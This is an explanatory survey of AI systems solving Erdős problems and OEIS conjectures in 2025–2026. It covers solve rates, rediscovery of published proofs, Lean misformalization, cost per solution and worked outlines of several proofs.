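The automatic check let many bad proofs through. Of the 200 answers that people could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid but missed the point of the question, and were often trivial. Aletheia did not have the conventions set out on Bloom's site, so it often misread technical terms. In problem 75, the mistake was in Erdős's own paper. The check may also have rejected some good proofs, since the team graded none of the 488 answers that failed it.

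Mathematicians, mostly non-specialists, first cut the 212 answers down to 27, working quickly and accepting some misjudgements. Specialists then read those 27 closely and asked outside experts whether the solutions were new. The slowest step was finding out whether a solution already existed. At one point the team had nine apparently new solutions, but the number fell as people found earlier ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists five new solutions and eight old ones, the count before the last correction.

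For five of the nine known answers, Aletheia pointed to the published solution. For the other four, it wrote a correct proof, and people later found an older proof. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism" in such cases, because a model may reproduce training data without identifying the source.

The four new results are modest. Problem 654 concerns n points in the plane, no four of them on a circle, and asks whether some point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia put half the points on the vertical axis, at heights 3ᵏ and −3ᵏ, and half on the horizontal axis, at 2ʲ and −2ʲ. Any point on one axis is equally far from the two points of each pair on the other, so it has fewer than 3n/4 different distances. A circle through four of the points would cross each axis twice. By the intersecting chords theorem, some power of 3 would equal a power of 2, which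 is impossible. The team counted this as a partial solution because Erdős had elsewhere added the condition that no three points lie on a line. Aletheia's answer to that version was wrong.

In the team's judgement, none of the four would make a research paper by itself, and some are at the level of student exercises for someone who knows the literature. The best was problem 1051, about whether certain infinite sums are irrational. Mathematicians later worked with Aletheia to extend that solution into a paper.

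### Ordinary language and Lean compared

A system that works in ordinary language can attempt any problem a person can read, and it can use any published theorem. Aletheia solved problem 652, another question about distances, by reducing it to a 1998 theorem of Pach and Sharir on how often points can lie on a family of curves. It quoted the theorem with the wrong exponents and credited it to a 1992 paper that the team could not trace. The argument still worked once the exponents were corrected. Lean would have caught the misquotation, but it would also have required a formal proof of the correct theorem.

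Lean also settles disputes about whether a proof is complete. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051. Four accepted it, and one rejected it because it justified a key step only by citing "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". They never agreed, and the team published the proof from a different run.

People can translate a proof into Lean after finding it, but this takes considerable work. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a group of AI agents that translated seven theorems from two papers, including the solutions to problems 1051 and 1196. The translation contains 258 lemmas and theorems. A commercial prover had failed on both papers after tens of hours. Experts still have to check what a proof means and whether it is new.

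The earlier sweep found four new solutions among 700 problems, or 0.6%, compared with 2.5% for the formal run. The first rate is based on numbered problems and excludes results that were already known, while the second is based on Lean statements and includes problem 846, which follows from a published theorem. Under the earlier team's rules, AlphaProof Nexus has new results, some of them partial, on six problems, or 2.2% of the stand-in figure of 275.

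The adjusted rate is still almost four times as high, though both counts are very small. AlphaProof Nexus had a later model and up to 3,000 episodes per statement, while the sweep produced one final answer per problem. The formal run also covered only problems that someone had stated in Lean, and those are probably easier on average. But the sweep and similar efforts had already removed some of the easiest problems from the open list. No one has separated these effects, so the gap does not show that working in Lean is the better method.

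### Why so many problems were open

Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia settled had stayed open because they were obscure, and that the right expert could easily have settled any of them except perhaps 1051. On Bloom's site, "open" means roughly that at least one mathematician has searched online for a published solution and found none. For example, a passing remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, but the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 is a variant of a problem used in 2012 to choose China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

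Others had already used AI to find such answers. In their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list ten problems for which they found published solutions missing from the catalogue, and ten more with noteworthy partial results. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the catalogue's 1,105 problems were labelled "open". Sawhney and Sellke note that mathematicians had spent real effort on problems that had already been solved.

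Mathematicians rarely publish a result and then discover that it was already known, but this happens often with AI solutions to Erdős problems. Feng and colleagues think the reason is that these solutions are too simple to attract notice when a person finds them. They consider it plausible that people also found the apparently new solutions years ago and never thought them worth publishing.

Bloom expected something similar when he built the site. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* quotes a blog post in which he wondered whether modern mathematics "could clear up many of these more obscure problems", leaving "a core of interesting, difficult problems" to mark the limits of current knowledge. Gathering the problems in one place was enough to clear up many of them before the surge of interest in AI solutions. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111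 problems moved from "open" to "solved", some because people had found or confirmed old proofs.

### Tao on unreported failures

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public wiki that records AI contributions to Erdős problems. Its data stop at 30 June 2026. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature. One of the warnings Tao attached to the wiki, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, is that hardly anyone has seriously studied many of the easier problems.

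A list of contributions does not show how many attempts failed. In a post on 17 January, Tao (2026) explained that people and companies have little reason to report failed attempts, and that such reports spread less widely when they do appear. He recommended *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that records failures as well as successes. Its labels distinguish partial progress, plausible but unchecked arguments, verified solutions and rediscoveries of known results.

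Tao used that database to estimate the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, that is roughly 6 to 12 solutions, enough for weeks of news coverage. He added that the successes were overwhelmingly among the easier problems, and that the typical Erdős problem was not yet within reach. His estimate was for the public models of January 2026, and later models have done better. However, the formal run's 2.5% is only slightly above his estimate, and it came from a much longer search on each problem.

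In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao also said that models were very good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones. In his later essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he wrote that announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing used, and how far earlier literature had dealt with the problem.

In another January post, Tao described a trade-off between how much of a solution came from AI and how difficult or new the solution was. The fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique. The difficult research papers at the other extreme were written mostly by people, with AI supplying code, references or pictures.

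### Three problems given to public models

Bloom told Quanta he was surprised that, until OpenAI's announcement in May 2026, most new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models. Two of them were Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate and co-author of the sweep, and his friend Liam Price, who had dropped out of university. In December 2025 they began giving batches of problems to GPT-5.2. The model made little headway when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier.

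On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333, a question about sums of sets of whole numbers. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had answered the question in a 1977 paper. Aletheia had found that answer too, but Feng and colleagues were holding back their results until they had checked them all. Barreto asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully and said he had now made this mistake twice.

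By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution to problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto used Aristotle, the prover that had settled problem 124, to produce a proof in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates that proof back into ordinary mathematics.

The problem asks how large a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, where a and b are both a sizeable fraction of n but not too close to it. The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that a + b − n is k. The larger product divided by the smaller is then

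C(2m, m) / C(m + k, k)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The task is to make this a whole number when k is about a given multiple of log n.

The main tool is Kummer's theorem, by which the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. For example, when m = 3 and p = 2, the sum 11 + 11 = 110 has two carries, and C(6, 3) = 20 is divisible by 2 exactly twice. For each prime up to 2k and most values of m, there are plenty of carries, and none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of that prime. When M is large, the exceptions for all these primes together are too few to fill the range from M to 2M, so some m in that range works for every prime up to 2k. Primes above 2k never cause a problem.

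This is close to older work. Published solutions to an earlier Erdős problem show that C(2m, m) is divisible by the product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) for almost all m, if k is a small enough multiple of log m. Since C(m + k, k) divides that product, the older result already covers small multiples of log m, while the new proof covers every multiple. Carl Pomerance had also used Kummer's theorem on similar questions, and after the AI proof appeared he extended his method to reach similar results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes problem 728 as "open but minor", which seems fair.

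Obscurity explains much less in the case of Problem 1196. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as with the primes or the numbers from 11 to 20. Erdős measured such a set by adding 1/(a log a) over all its members a. In 1966 he, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that when all the members are large, the sum cannot be much more than 1. Jared Duker Lichtman, a specialist at Stanford, had proved an upper bound of about 1.399.

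Physics World reports that Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement. The model produced a proof, which *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reworks and extends. Lichtman, Price and Tao are among the paper's co-authors.

The proof starts with a number n and repeatedly divides it by a randomly chosen prime power. If a power of the prime p divides n, the chance of choosing it is log p / log n. For n = 12, the possible divisors are 2, 4 and 3, with chances of about 28%, 28% and 44%. These add up to 100% because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. Each number in the chain divides all the ones before it, so no chain can contain two members of a primitive set.

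Many such chains can come down together from very large numbers, with an amount 1/(n log n) passing through each n. Alexeev and colleagues show that the amount reaching n from its multiples matches this with an error of order 1/(n log² n). They also show that the total amount passing from numbers above x to numbers below x is 1 plus an error of order 1/log x. If all the members of a primitive set are at least x, each chain passes through the set at most once. The sum Erdős measured, which adds up the amounts at the set's members, is therefore at most 1 plus an error of order 1/log x.

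Earlier authors had always, in effect, divided by the largest prime factor, as Erdős did in 1935. For a wider class of sets connected with that rule, the conjectured limit is wrong by a factor of about 1.78. Alexeev and colleagues say this helps explain why choosing the divisor at random worked better, and that researchers seem to have overlooked the random method since Erdős's paper. The method also settled problem 1217 and gave a shorter proof of problem 164, which Lichtman had already solved. The first proof of problem 1196 was autonomous and new to specialists, so it does not fit the trade-off Tao described in January.

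### Testing the explanation on the nine solved statements

Obscurity is a good explanation for why five of the nine statements AlphaProof Nexus solved had stayed open: those from problems 26, 152 and 846, and both parts of 741. Published work already contained much of the answer to 26 and 846. Problem 152 has no known earlier partial results, and nobody had settled what part (i) of 741 meant.

Problem 138 is a mixed case, because van der Waerden numbers are famous but the agent answered only a side question about them.

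Obscurity is least convincing as an explanation for problem 125 and the two parts of problem 12, because specialists had already published on them. As with problem 1196, the specialists had pursued particular approaches, and a fairly short proof was available by another route. These problems had not received enough attention for people to have tried all the simple ideas.

Looking only at solved problems can also make obscurity seem more important than it is. Suppose 70% of the 353 statements had attracted little earlier work. About six of any nine chosen at random would be obscure, even if obscurity made no difference to the agent's chances. A proper test, which nobody has published, would compare the amount of earlier work on the nine solved problems and on the 344 it left unsolved, for instance by counting papers about each problem.

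Obscurity was not enough to make a problem easy for Aletheia. Its sweep covered nearly the whole open list, so it probably included the seven problems on which AlphaProof Nexus later made progress. None of them is among Aletheia's 13. Aletheia may have answered one or two in a sense that the graders rejected, which could easily have happened with the density questions in problems 125 and 741. For the rest, it either found no proof or found one that failed its own check. Problem 152 was just as obscure in December as a few months later, when a newer model solved it with a far longer search.

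## Easier and harder collections: OEIS conjectures and FrontierMath Erdős

AlphaProof Nexus did much better on conjectures from the OEIS, the public catalogue of whole-number sequences. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran it on 492 of these conjectures, and it proved 44 (8.9%), three and a half times its rate on the Erdős problems. They used the same agent for both sets, so most of the difference probably comes from the problems.

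### Choosing the 492 conjectures

An OEIS entry gives the first terms of a sequence and a definition. Many entries also contain conjectures, often patterns that a contributor noticed in the numbers but could not prove. The team collected 2,649 conjectures that were still open and asked Gemini to pick 500 that were non-trivial, mathematically interesting and suited to automated proving, while avoiding famous open problems. Eight of the 500 later dropped out because they were incompatible with a new version of Lean. For the Erdős run, by contrast, the team took every open statement in the repository.

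This selection helped the agent because Gemini chose conjectures it rated as manageable for a prover and left out those on which many people had already failed. The 8.9% success rate therefore applies to a favourable fifth of the collection. If the agent could have proved none of the conjectures Gemini left out, its rate on all 2,649 would have been 1.7%, lower than its rate on the Erdős statements. The true rate for the full collection probably lies between 1.7% and 8.9%.

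Few of the 492 conjectures seem to have attracted much work. In *OEIS Open*, a later study of the same set, Adamczewski (2026) traced them to 127 people, one of whom, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37%. For 47% of the conjectures, the OEIS entry lists no links or references. These figures concern the sequences, so they are only a rough guide to how many people had worked on the conjectures.

A Gemini-based agent also wrote the Lean statements. To guard against misformalization, the team added test lemmas stating that the Lean definition gives the right first few terms of the sequence. The prover had to prove these before it attempted the conjecture. The lemmas test only the sequence, so an error in the formalized conjecture could still go undetected. The team reviewed the solved conjectures by hand and counted 44 as correctly formalized and previously unproved. Adamczewski notes that DeepMind's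 public repository contains 38 of the proofs.

### One OEIS conjecture worked through

Entry A051293 counts the non-empty subsets of the numbers from 1 to n whose average is a whole number. For n = 3 there are five: {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Benoit Cloitre conjectured in 2003 that for large n the count is very close to

(2ⁿ⁺¹ / n) × (1 + 1/n + 3/n² + 13/n³ + 75/n⁴ + 541/n⁵)

with an error that becomes negligible even beside the last term.

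A subset with k members has a whole-number average when k divides its sum. If the sums were spread evenly over the k possible remainders, 1/k of the subsets of size k would qualify. The total would then be the sum of C(n, k)/k over all sizes k, where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of size k. The agent proved that the true total differs from this estimate by at most 2n × 2^(n/2). For n = 100, that is less than one hundred-billionth of the estimate.

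A standard identity turns the sum of C(n, k)/k into the sum of (2ʲ − 1)/j for j from 1 to n. The −1 makes almost no difference. What remains is 2ʲ/j, where each term is nearly twice the one before, so the last few terms supply almost the whole total. Counting back from the end with j = n − i, each term becomes

(2ⁿ / n) × (1/2ⁱ) × (1 + i/n + i²/n² + i³/n³ + …)

The coefficients now come from infinite sums. Adding 1/2ⁱ over all i from 0 upwards gives 2, adding i/2ⁱ gives 2, and adding i²/2ⁱ gives 6. The next three sums are 26, 150 and 1,082. Halving all six gives 1, 1, 3, 13, 75 and 541, as Cloitre conjectured.

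One of the later models in Adamczewski's study proved the conjecture in this way for $33. AlphaProof Nexus instead worked backwards from Cloitre's formula, showing that it grows from each n to the next by almost exactly 2ⁿ/n and that the small mismatches never add up to anything significant. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that much of the work had gone into finding the formula, and that the agent carried out the potentially tedious steps that confirm it. They also think the conjecture had probably received little attention.

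### Later models on the same 492

Tom Adamczewski, a researcher at Epoch AI, ran general-purpose language models in a simple loop on the 492 Lean statements. Each model had a command line, a text editor, Lean with Mathlib, and software for calculation. It had a budget of $50 per conjecture and could prove or disprove it. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%.

Opus 4.8 thus settled more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus. Adamczewski puts its average cost per success at about $10, and the DeepMind team told him that theirs was roughly the same. He takes the result as a sign that models do better with simple tools and freedom to choose their approach than with an elaborate search. The comparison cannot establish this, because the models also differ, with Opus 4.8 released about three months after the Gemini 3.1 Pro model used in AlphaProof Nexus.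 In his tests, neither a more complex agent nor a library of 476,000 mathematics papers improved the scores, which suggests that the model accounts for most of the gain.

Spending ten times as much also raised the solve rate by roughly ten percentage points, with no clear sign of levelling off. On a random subset of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200 each, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved the fewest, at 29%, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43% and Claude Fable 5 solved 44%. From this subset, Adamczewski estimates that the best model would settle about 216 of the 492 conjectures at $200 each.

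Some of the successes were disproofs by calculation. In 2013, Sun made a conjecture about how soon the numbers 2ᵏ − k produce every possible remainder when divided by n. For n = 550,172, his bound requires every remainder to have appeared before k reaches 17,135,926. Claude Fable 5 found that the remainder 63,945 does not appear for any k below 17,135,927, and proved this in Lean for $56. Patterns in tables of numbers can fail far beyond the range anyone has checked. A prover that can run and certify large calculations has an advantage on such conjectures that it lacks on most of the Erdős problems.

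The later scores are less reliable than DeepMind's 44, because Adamczewski used the automatic formalizations without checking them further. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, Adamczewski (2026) told a mailing list of OEIS contributors that his runs had together resolved 160 of the 492 conjectures. Members found mistakes within hours. Antti Karttunen pointed out that one supposed disproof was based on a confusion between two sequences. D. S. McNeil found another that refuted a claim about positive integers by taking n = 0, which the Lean statement did not exclude. Each disproof had cost about a dollar or less, and Adamczewski advised the list to be sceptical of any conjecture settled for under $5. Models settle broken statements cheaply, so misformalization probably inflates the 30% somewhat. DeepMind's review should have removed such cases from its 8.9%.

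A second proof checker made a smaller difference and would lower Opus 4.8's total from 147 to 144. It rejected submissions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that the first checker had run out of resources to check.

### Problems chosen for difficulty

Epoch AI and Bloom built a benchmark with the opposite aim. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026) explains that Bloom picked open problems that seemed to him difficult and mathematically significant. He included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. By his rough estimate, AI had so far solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

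The 65 problems Bloom chose give 68 conjectures. Three come from the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, one for each possible answer, so a proof of any one would settle all three. Otherwise, Adamczewski and Bloom tried to ensure that solving one problem would not immediately solve another. The choice still reflects Bloom's tastes, and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets.

Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search the same 476,000 papers, none later than 2022. A separate program checks the finished Lean proof against a trusted copy of the statement.

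Epoch AI first tested five models. A then-unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

GPT-6 Astra also solved a third problem in that run by disproving problem 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom do not count it because it cost $405, which was over the intended limit. OpenAI had not published the model's prices, so they metered its spending at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, and the attempts that hit the limit actually cost between $545 and $572 each.

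They then made further attempts with the same model, with larger budgets and different set-ups. These brought the total to five problems.

| Problem | Conjecture, simplified | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all sums of members of a set of n whole numbers differ, its largest member is at least a fixed multiple of 2ⁿ | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
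| 74 | A network can need infinitely many colours even if every finite part is almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from any n numbers involve far more than log n different primes | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network whose vertices average more than k − 2 neighbours contains every tree with k vertices | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to, but not including, 2 is the growth exponent for some problem about forbidden two-colourable networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

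All ten successes on problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and all four on the other problems cost more. A second run under the benchmark's rules would therefore probably solve the same two problems, while a limit of $700 might well have allowed three to five. But spending more did not solve most of the other conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining 63, two to five on each, and all failed.

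### The cost of a solution

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. This figure includes the failed attempts, unlike the few hundred dollars that DeepMind reported for each of its nine successes. The additional attempts were less efficient. All the attempts together used more than $220,000 of computing to solve five problems, or about $44,000 each.

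By the same accounting, the OEIS conjectures were much cheaper to settle. If each of Opus 4.8's 345 failures used its full $50, the failures would have cost $17,250 and the 147 successes about $1,500, or about $130 per settled conjecture. A problem from Bloom's list would have cost nearly 80 times as much, even with a newer model.

These costs include writing the proof in Lean, which can take far more effort than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture (problem 90) in May, the proof in ordinary language was 18 pages. Epoch AI reports that the later Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relies on a deep theorem that Mathlib did not contain. A model with a $300 limit could find such a proof and still score nothing, which is the risk behind Adamczewski and Bloom's warning about Lean scores.

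GPT-6 Astra's score on another Epoch AI benchmark shows how much the task matters. OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that mathematicians have already solved. The model only has to give an answer that a program can check. Bloom's problems have no known solutions, and they require a full formal proof. Both differences contribute to the gap between 98% and 3%.

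### Problem 1: sets with distinct sums

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he later called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have 16 subsets, counting the empty one, and each has a different sum. The first n powers of two always have this property, and the largest of them is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős asked how much smaller the largest number can be in other sets of n positive integers with this property.

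The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have 16 different sums, and the largest number is 7 instead of 8. Before 2026, the best construction for large n, by Tom Bohman, had a largest number of about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that there is a fixed c > 0 such that the largest number N in every such set of n numbers satisfies N ≥ c × 2ⁿ.

Counting gives a weaker bound. Choose each of the n numbers with probability 1/2. The standard deviation of the resulting sum is at most √n × N/2, so at least three-quarters of the 2ⁿ sums lie within √n × N of the average. That range contains only about 2√n × N whole numbers. Since the sums are all different, N must be at least about

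(3/8) × 2ⁿ / √n

Erdős and Leo Moser first proved a bound of this order, and later work has improved only the constant. The open question was whether the √n could be removed.

GPT-6 Astra proved that it cannot be removed entirely. For every ε > 0, there are sets of this kind with N ≤ ε × 2ⁿ, so no fixed c works.

The disproof uses linear algebra. If two different subsets of a₁, …, aₙ had the same sum, subtracting one sum from the other would give an equation

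c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₙaₙ = 0

in which every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1 and at least one is not 0. All the whole-number solutions (c₁, …, cₙ) of this equation form a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions. The sums are therefore all different when the grid contains no point, apart from the origin, whose coordinates are all −1, 0 or 1. For the powers of two, for instance, the grid contains the solution 2 × 1 − 2 = 0, which is harmless because it has a coefficient of 2. The difficulty is that smaller numbers satisfy more such equations, which packs the grid more tightly and makes the forbidden points harder to avoid.

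GPT-6 Astra constructed larger and larger square matrices of fractions whose determinants tend to zero. A determinant gives the volume of one cell of the grid that the matrix's rows generate, so these grids become more and more tightly packed. The matrices have other properties that let the model derive a suitable set of numbers from each. Bloom rewrote the argument in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. The proof does not establish how large n must be for a given ε, but Bloom expects a little more work would supply this.

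The result settles the conjecture but leaves part of Erdős's question open. N can fall below any fixed multiple of 2ⁿ, but not below some fixed multiple of 2ⁿ/√n, and the best possible rate between these limits is still unknown. Two of four attempts found a disproof, and Adamczewski and Bloom think the two disproofs are essentially the same.

Obscurity cannot explain why this problem stayed open for 95 years. Hard problems can also have short proofs. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, also drew decades of work, and Bloom describes GPT-6 Astra's proof of it as surprisingly short and elegant. The proof takes every ordering of a network's n vertices and counts the vertices joined to the first one. If the network has m edges, these counts add up to 2m × (n − 1)!. The proof then shows that if the network does not contain a given tree with k vertices, the same total is at most (k −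 2) × n!. It follows that m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a network with more edges than that must contain the tree.

### Seventeen of 68 by the end of October

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 (25%), according to the benchmark page for Adamczewski and Bloom's paper. This tally is not comparable with the 3% because it includes every known solution, whoever found it and whatever it cost. The page separates solutions from official benchmark runs, Epoch AI's other attempts, and outside work.

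Two of the 17 solutions came from the first official run, three came from Epoch AI's additional attempts in the original paper, and the other twelve came later. Many of the solutions are from OpenAI's October release, and nobody outside OpenAI can use those to calculate a solve rate under a $300 limit.

### Comparing across problems and models

The table shows the scores of five systems on three problem sets. An empty cell means nobody has published a full run of that kind.

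| System | 353 Erdős statements | OEIS conjectures | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 2.5% | 8.9% | |
| GPT-5.5 | | 26% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 43% (subset of 100) | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 44% (subset of 100) | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 3% |

Each row keeps the model fixed, so comparing results along it shows the effect of the problems. Three models that settled between 26% and 44% of the OEIS conjectures solved nothing on Bloom's list, although they had more money for each attempt. Chance cannot explain this drop. By the Wilson formula, no successes in 68 attempts is compatible with a solve rate of up to about 5%, far below 26%. The set-up cannot explain it either, because the more complex agent and the library of papers, which Epoch AI added for the harder benchmark, had made no difference on the OEIS conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol had an intermediate result in the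 h1 experiment, where it settled eight of 236 open statements (3.4%) from across Formal Conjectures.

Reading down a column shows how newer systems did on the same problems. Progress on one set can be a poor guide to progress on another. The best score on the full OEIS set rose from 8.9% to 30% within about three months of model releases. On Bloom's list, four models scored zero and the newest scored 3%. On the OEIS subset, the two newest models were only a few points ahead of their predecessors, so Adamczewski saw no qualitative jump there.

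The 2.5% and 3% rates are not comparable, because a weaker system achieved the first on a mixed set and a stronger one achieved the second on problems selected for difficulty. AlphaProof Nexus cannot have solved any of Bloom's conjectures that were among its 353 problems, since all of Bloom's were still open in August.

The OEIS results also aren't enough to predict how a newer model would do on the 353 Erdős problems. On the OEIS conjectures, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were about 4.3 times as high for Opus 4.8 as for AlphaProof Nexus. Suppose a newer model improved the odds on every Erdős problem by the same factor. If each of the 353 had started with a 2.5% chance of being solved, the newer model would solve about 36. If nine had started at 90% and the other 344 at 0.1%, it would solve about ten. Both starting points fit the original count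 of nine, so the forecast depends on how close the failed attempts came to success.

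## What has happened to the open Erdős problems since May 2026

On 20 May 2026, one day before DeepMind's team reported its nine solutions, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a much more famous Erdős conjecture. OpenAI published more results in August and October. The number of open problems in Bloom's catalogue had fallen only modestly by mid-October, and most of the 344 statements that AlphaProof Nexus left unsolved were probably still open.

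### Problem 90: points one unit apart

Problem 90, from 1946, asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by picking a longer distance within the grid and rescaling. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65, counting each order and sign of the coordinate differences. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns that distance into 1.

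These sums of squares come from the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Here 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 splits into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which are the two ways of reaching 65. Each further prime that splits doubles the number of neighbours. But the primes must all be different, so they get larger, and if their product is much more than n, the distance no longer fits inside the grid. The best total this method gives is about

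n^(1 + C / log log n)

for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent tends to zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that in every arrangement the exponent tends to 1 in this way.

OpenAI (2026) reports that its model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems called number fields. The degree of a number field is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its members, so the field containing the Gaussian integers has degree 2.

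A rough count shows why a high degree helps. In a field of degree d, one ordinary prime can split into as many as d factors. The number of neighbours can then grow like Bᵈ, for some B > 1, without any larger primes. If the number of points n grows only like Cᵈ, then

Bᵈ = n^δ, where δ = log B / log C

and this is a fixed power of n. The difficulty is to find fields of higher and higher degree for which C stays the same. The model obtained them from infinite class field towers, which are endless chains of number fields, each containing the one before. A body of results called Golod–Shafarevich theory shows that some of these chains really do go on for ever.

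The model's proof gives no value for δ. Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that δ = 0.014 works. The best upper bound, from 1984, is still a constant times n^(4/3), so the true growth rate is unknown.

This success differs from the nine AlphaProof Nexus proofs, which used elementary tools, mostly on questions that few people had studied. Noga Alon, also of Princeton, thinks every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had considered the unit distance problem. Algebraic number theorists were familiar with the tools that resolved it, but nobody had expected those tools to matter for distances in the plane.

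Mathematicians also had evidence for Erdős's conjecture, because they had shown that it holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. A column from the Mathematical Association of America argues that the model contributed by assuming that Erdős was wrong and by continuing to apply known approaches until it found a counterexample. On that view, the problem resembles problem 12 on a much larger scale, because specialists had worked hard on it but had mostly tried to prove the conjecture.

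OpenAI describes the model as a new general-purpose reasoner with no special training for mathematics. The model produced this proof while OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper with a streamlined version. OpenAI did not say how many problems were in the collection or how many the model failed to solve, so its solve rate is unknown.

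The model wrote its proof in ordinary language, so it could cite known theorems of number theory without formalizing them.

According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues used related techniques to disprove another Erdős conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, for real numbers, but the version for whole numbers remains open. The conjecture holds that no set can have both few different sums and few different products. For example, the numbers from 1 to n have few sums but many products, and the reverse is true of the powers of two.

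### Problems 146, 180 and 183

On 1 August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which reports results from an internal version of Astra, a model the company had not yet released. Two of the ten results settle three Erdős problems.

Problem 183 concerns networks in which every two points are joined by a link in one of k colours. Once the network is large enough, some triangle must have all its links in one colour. This takes 6 points with two colours and 17 with three. Erdős asked how fast the number of points needed grows with k.

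Two simple arguments limit the growth. For the lower limit, take two copies of a network without a single-colour triangle and join them entirely in a new colour. No triangle has all its links in the new colour, so each extra colour at least doubles the possible size. For the upper limit, with k colours, at least one in k of the links from any point share a colour, and the points at their far ends cannot use that colour among themselves. So the k-th colour multiplies the size by at most about k. These limits left open whether the number eventually outgrows Cᵏ for every constant C, and Astra proved that it does. The unsolved $500 question in problem 138 has the same form but concerns van der Waerden numbers.

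Astra found counterexamples to problems 146 and 180, which both concern how many links a network can have without containing some forbidden pattern. In problem 146, Erdős conjectured a limit for two-colourable patterns in which every part has a point with few neighbours. Problem 180 asks whether one pattern alone essentially sets the limit when several are forbidden together.

OpenAI says the mathematical arguments came from the model. Its staff used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalized each result in Lean. Bloom, who had helped check the unit distance proof, rated the August results above it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

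The tokens for all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, or $200 each, which is close to DeepMind's few hundred dollars per problem. Both figures exclude the failures. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out on the day that OpenAI had not said how many problems it tried without success. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, confirmed that there were others. They were major problems, and OpenAI had not spent much on each.

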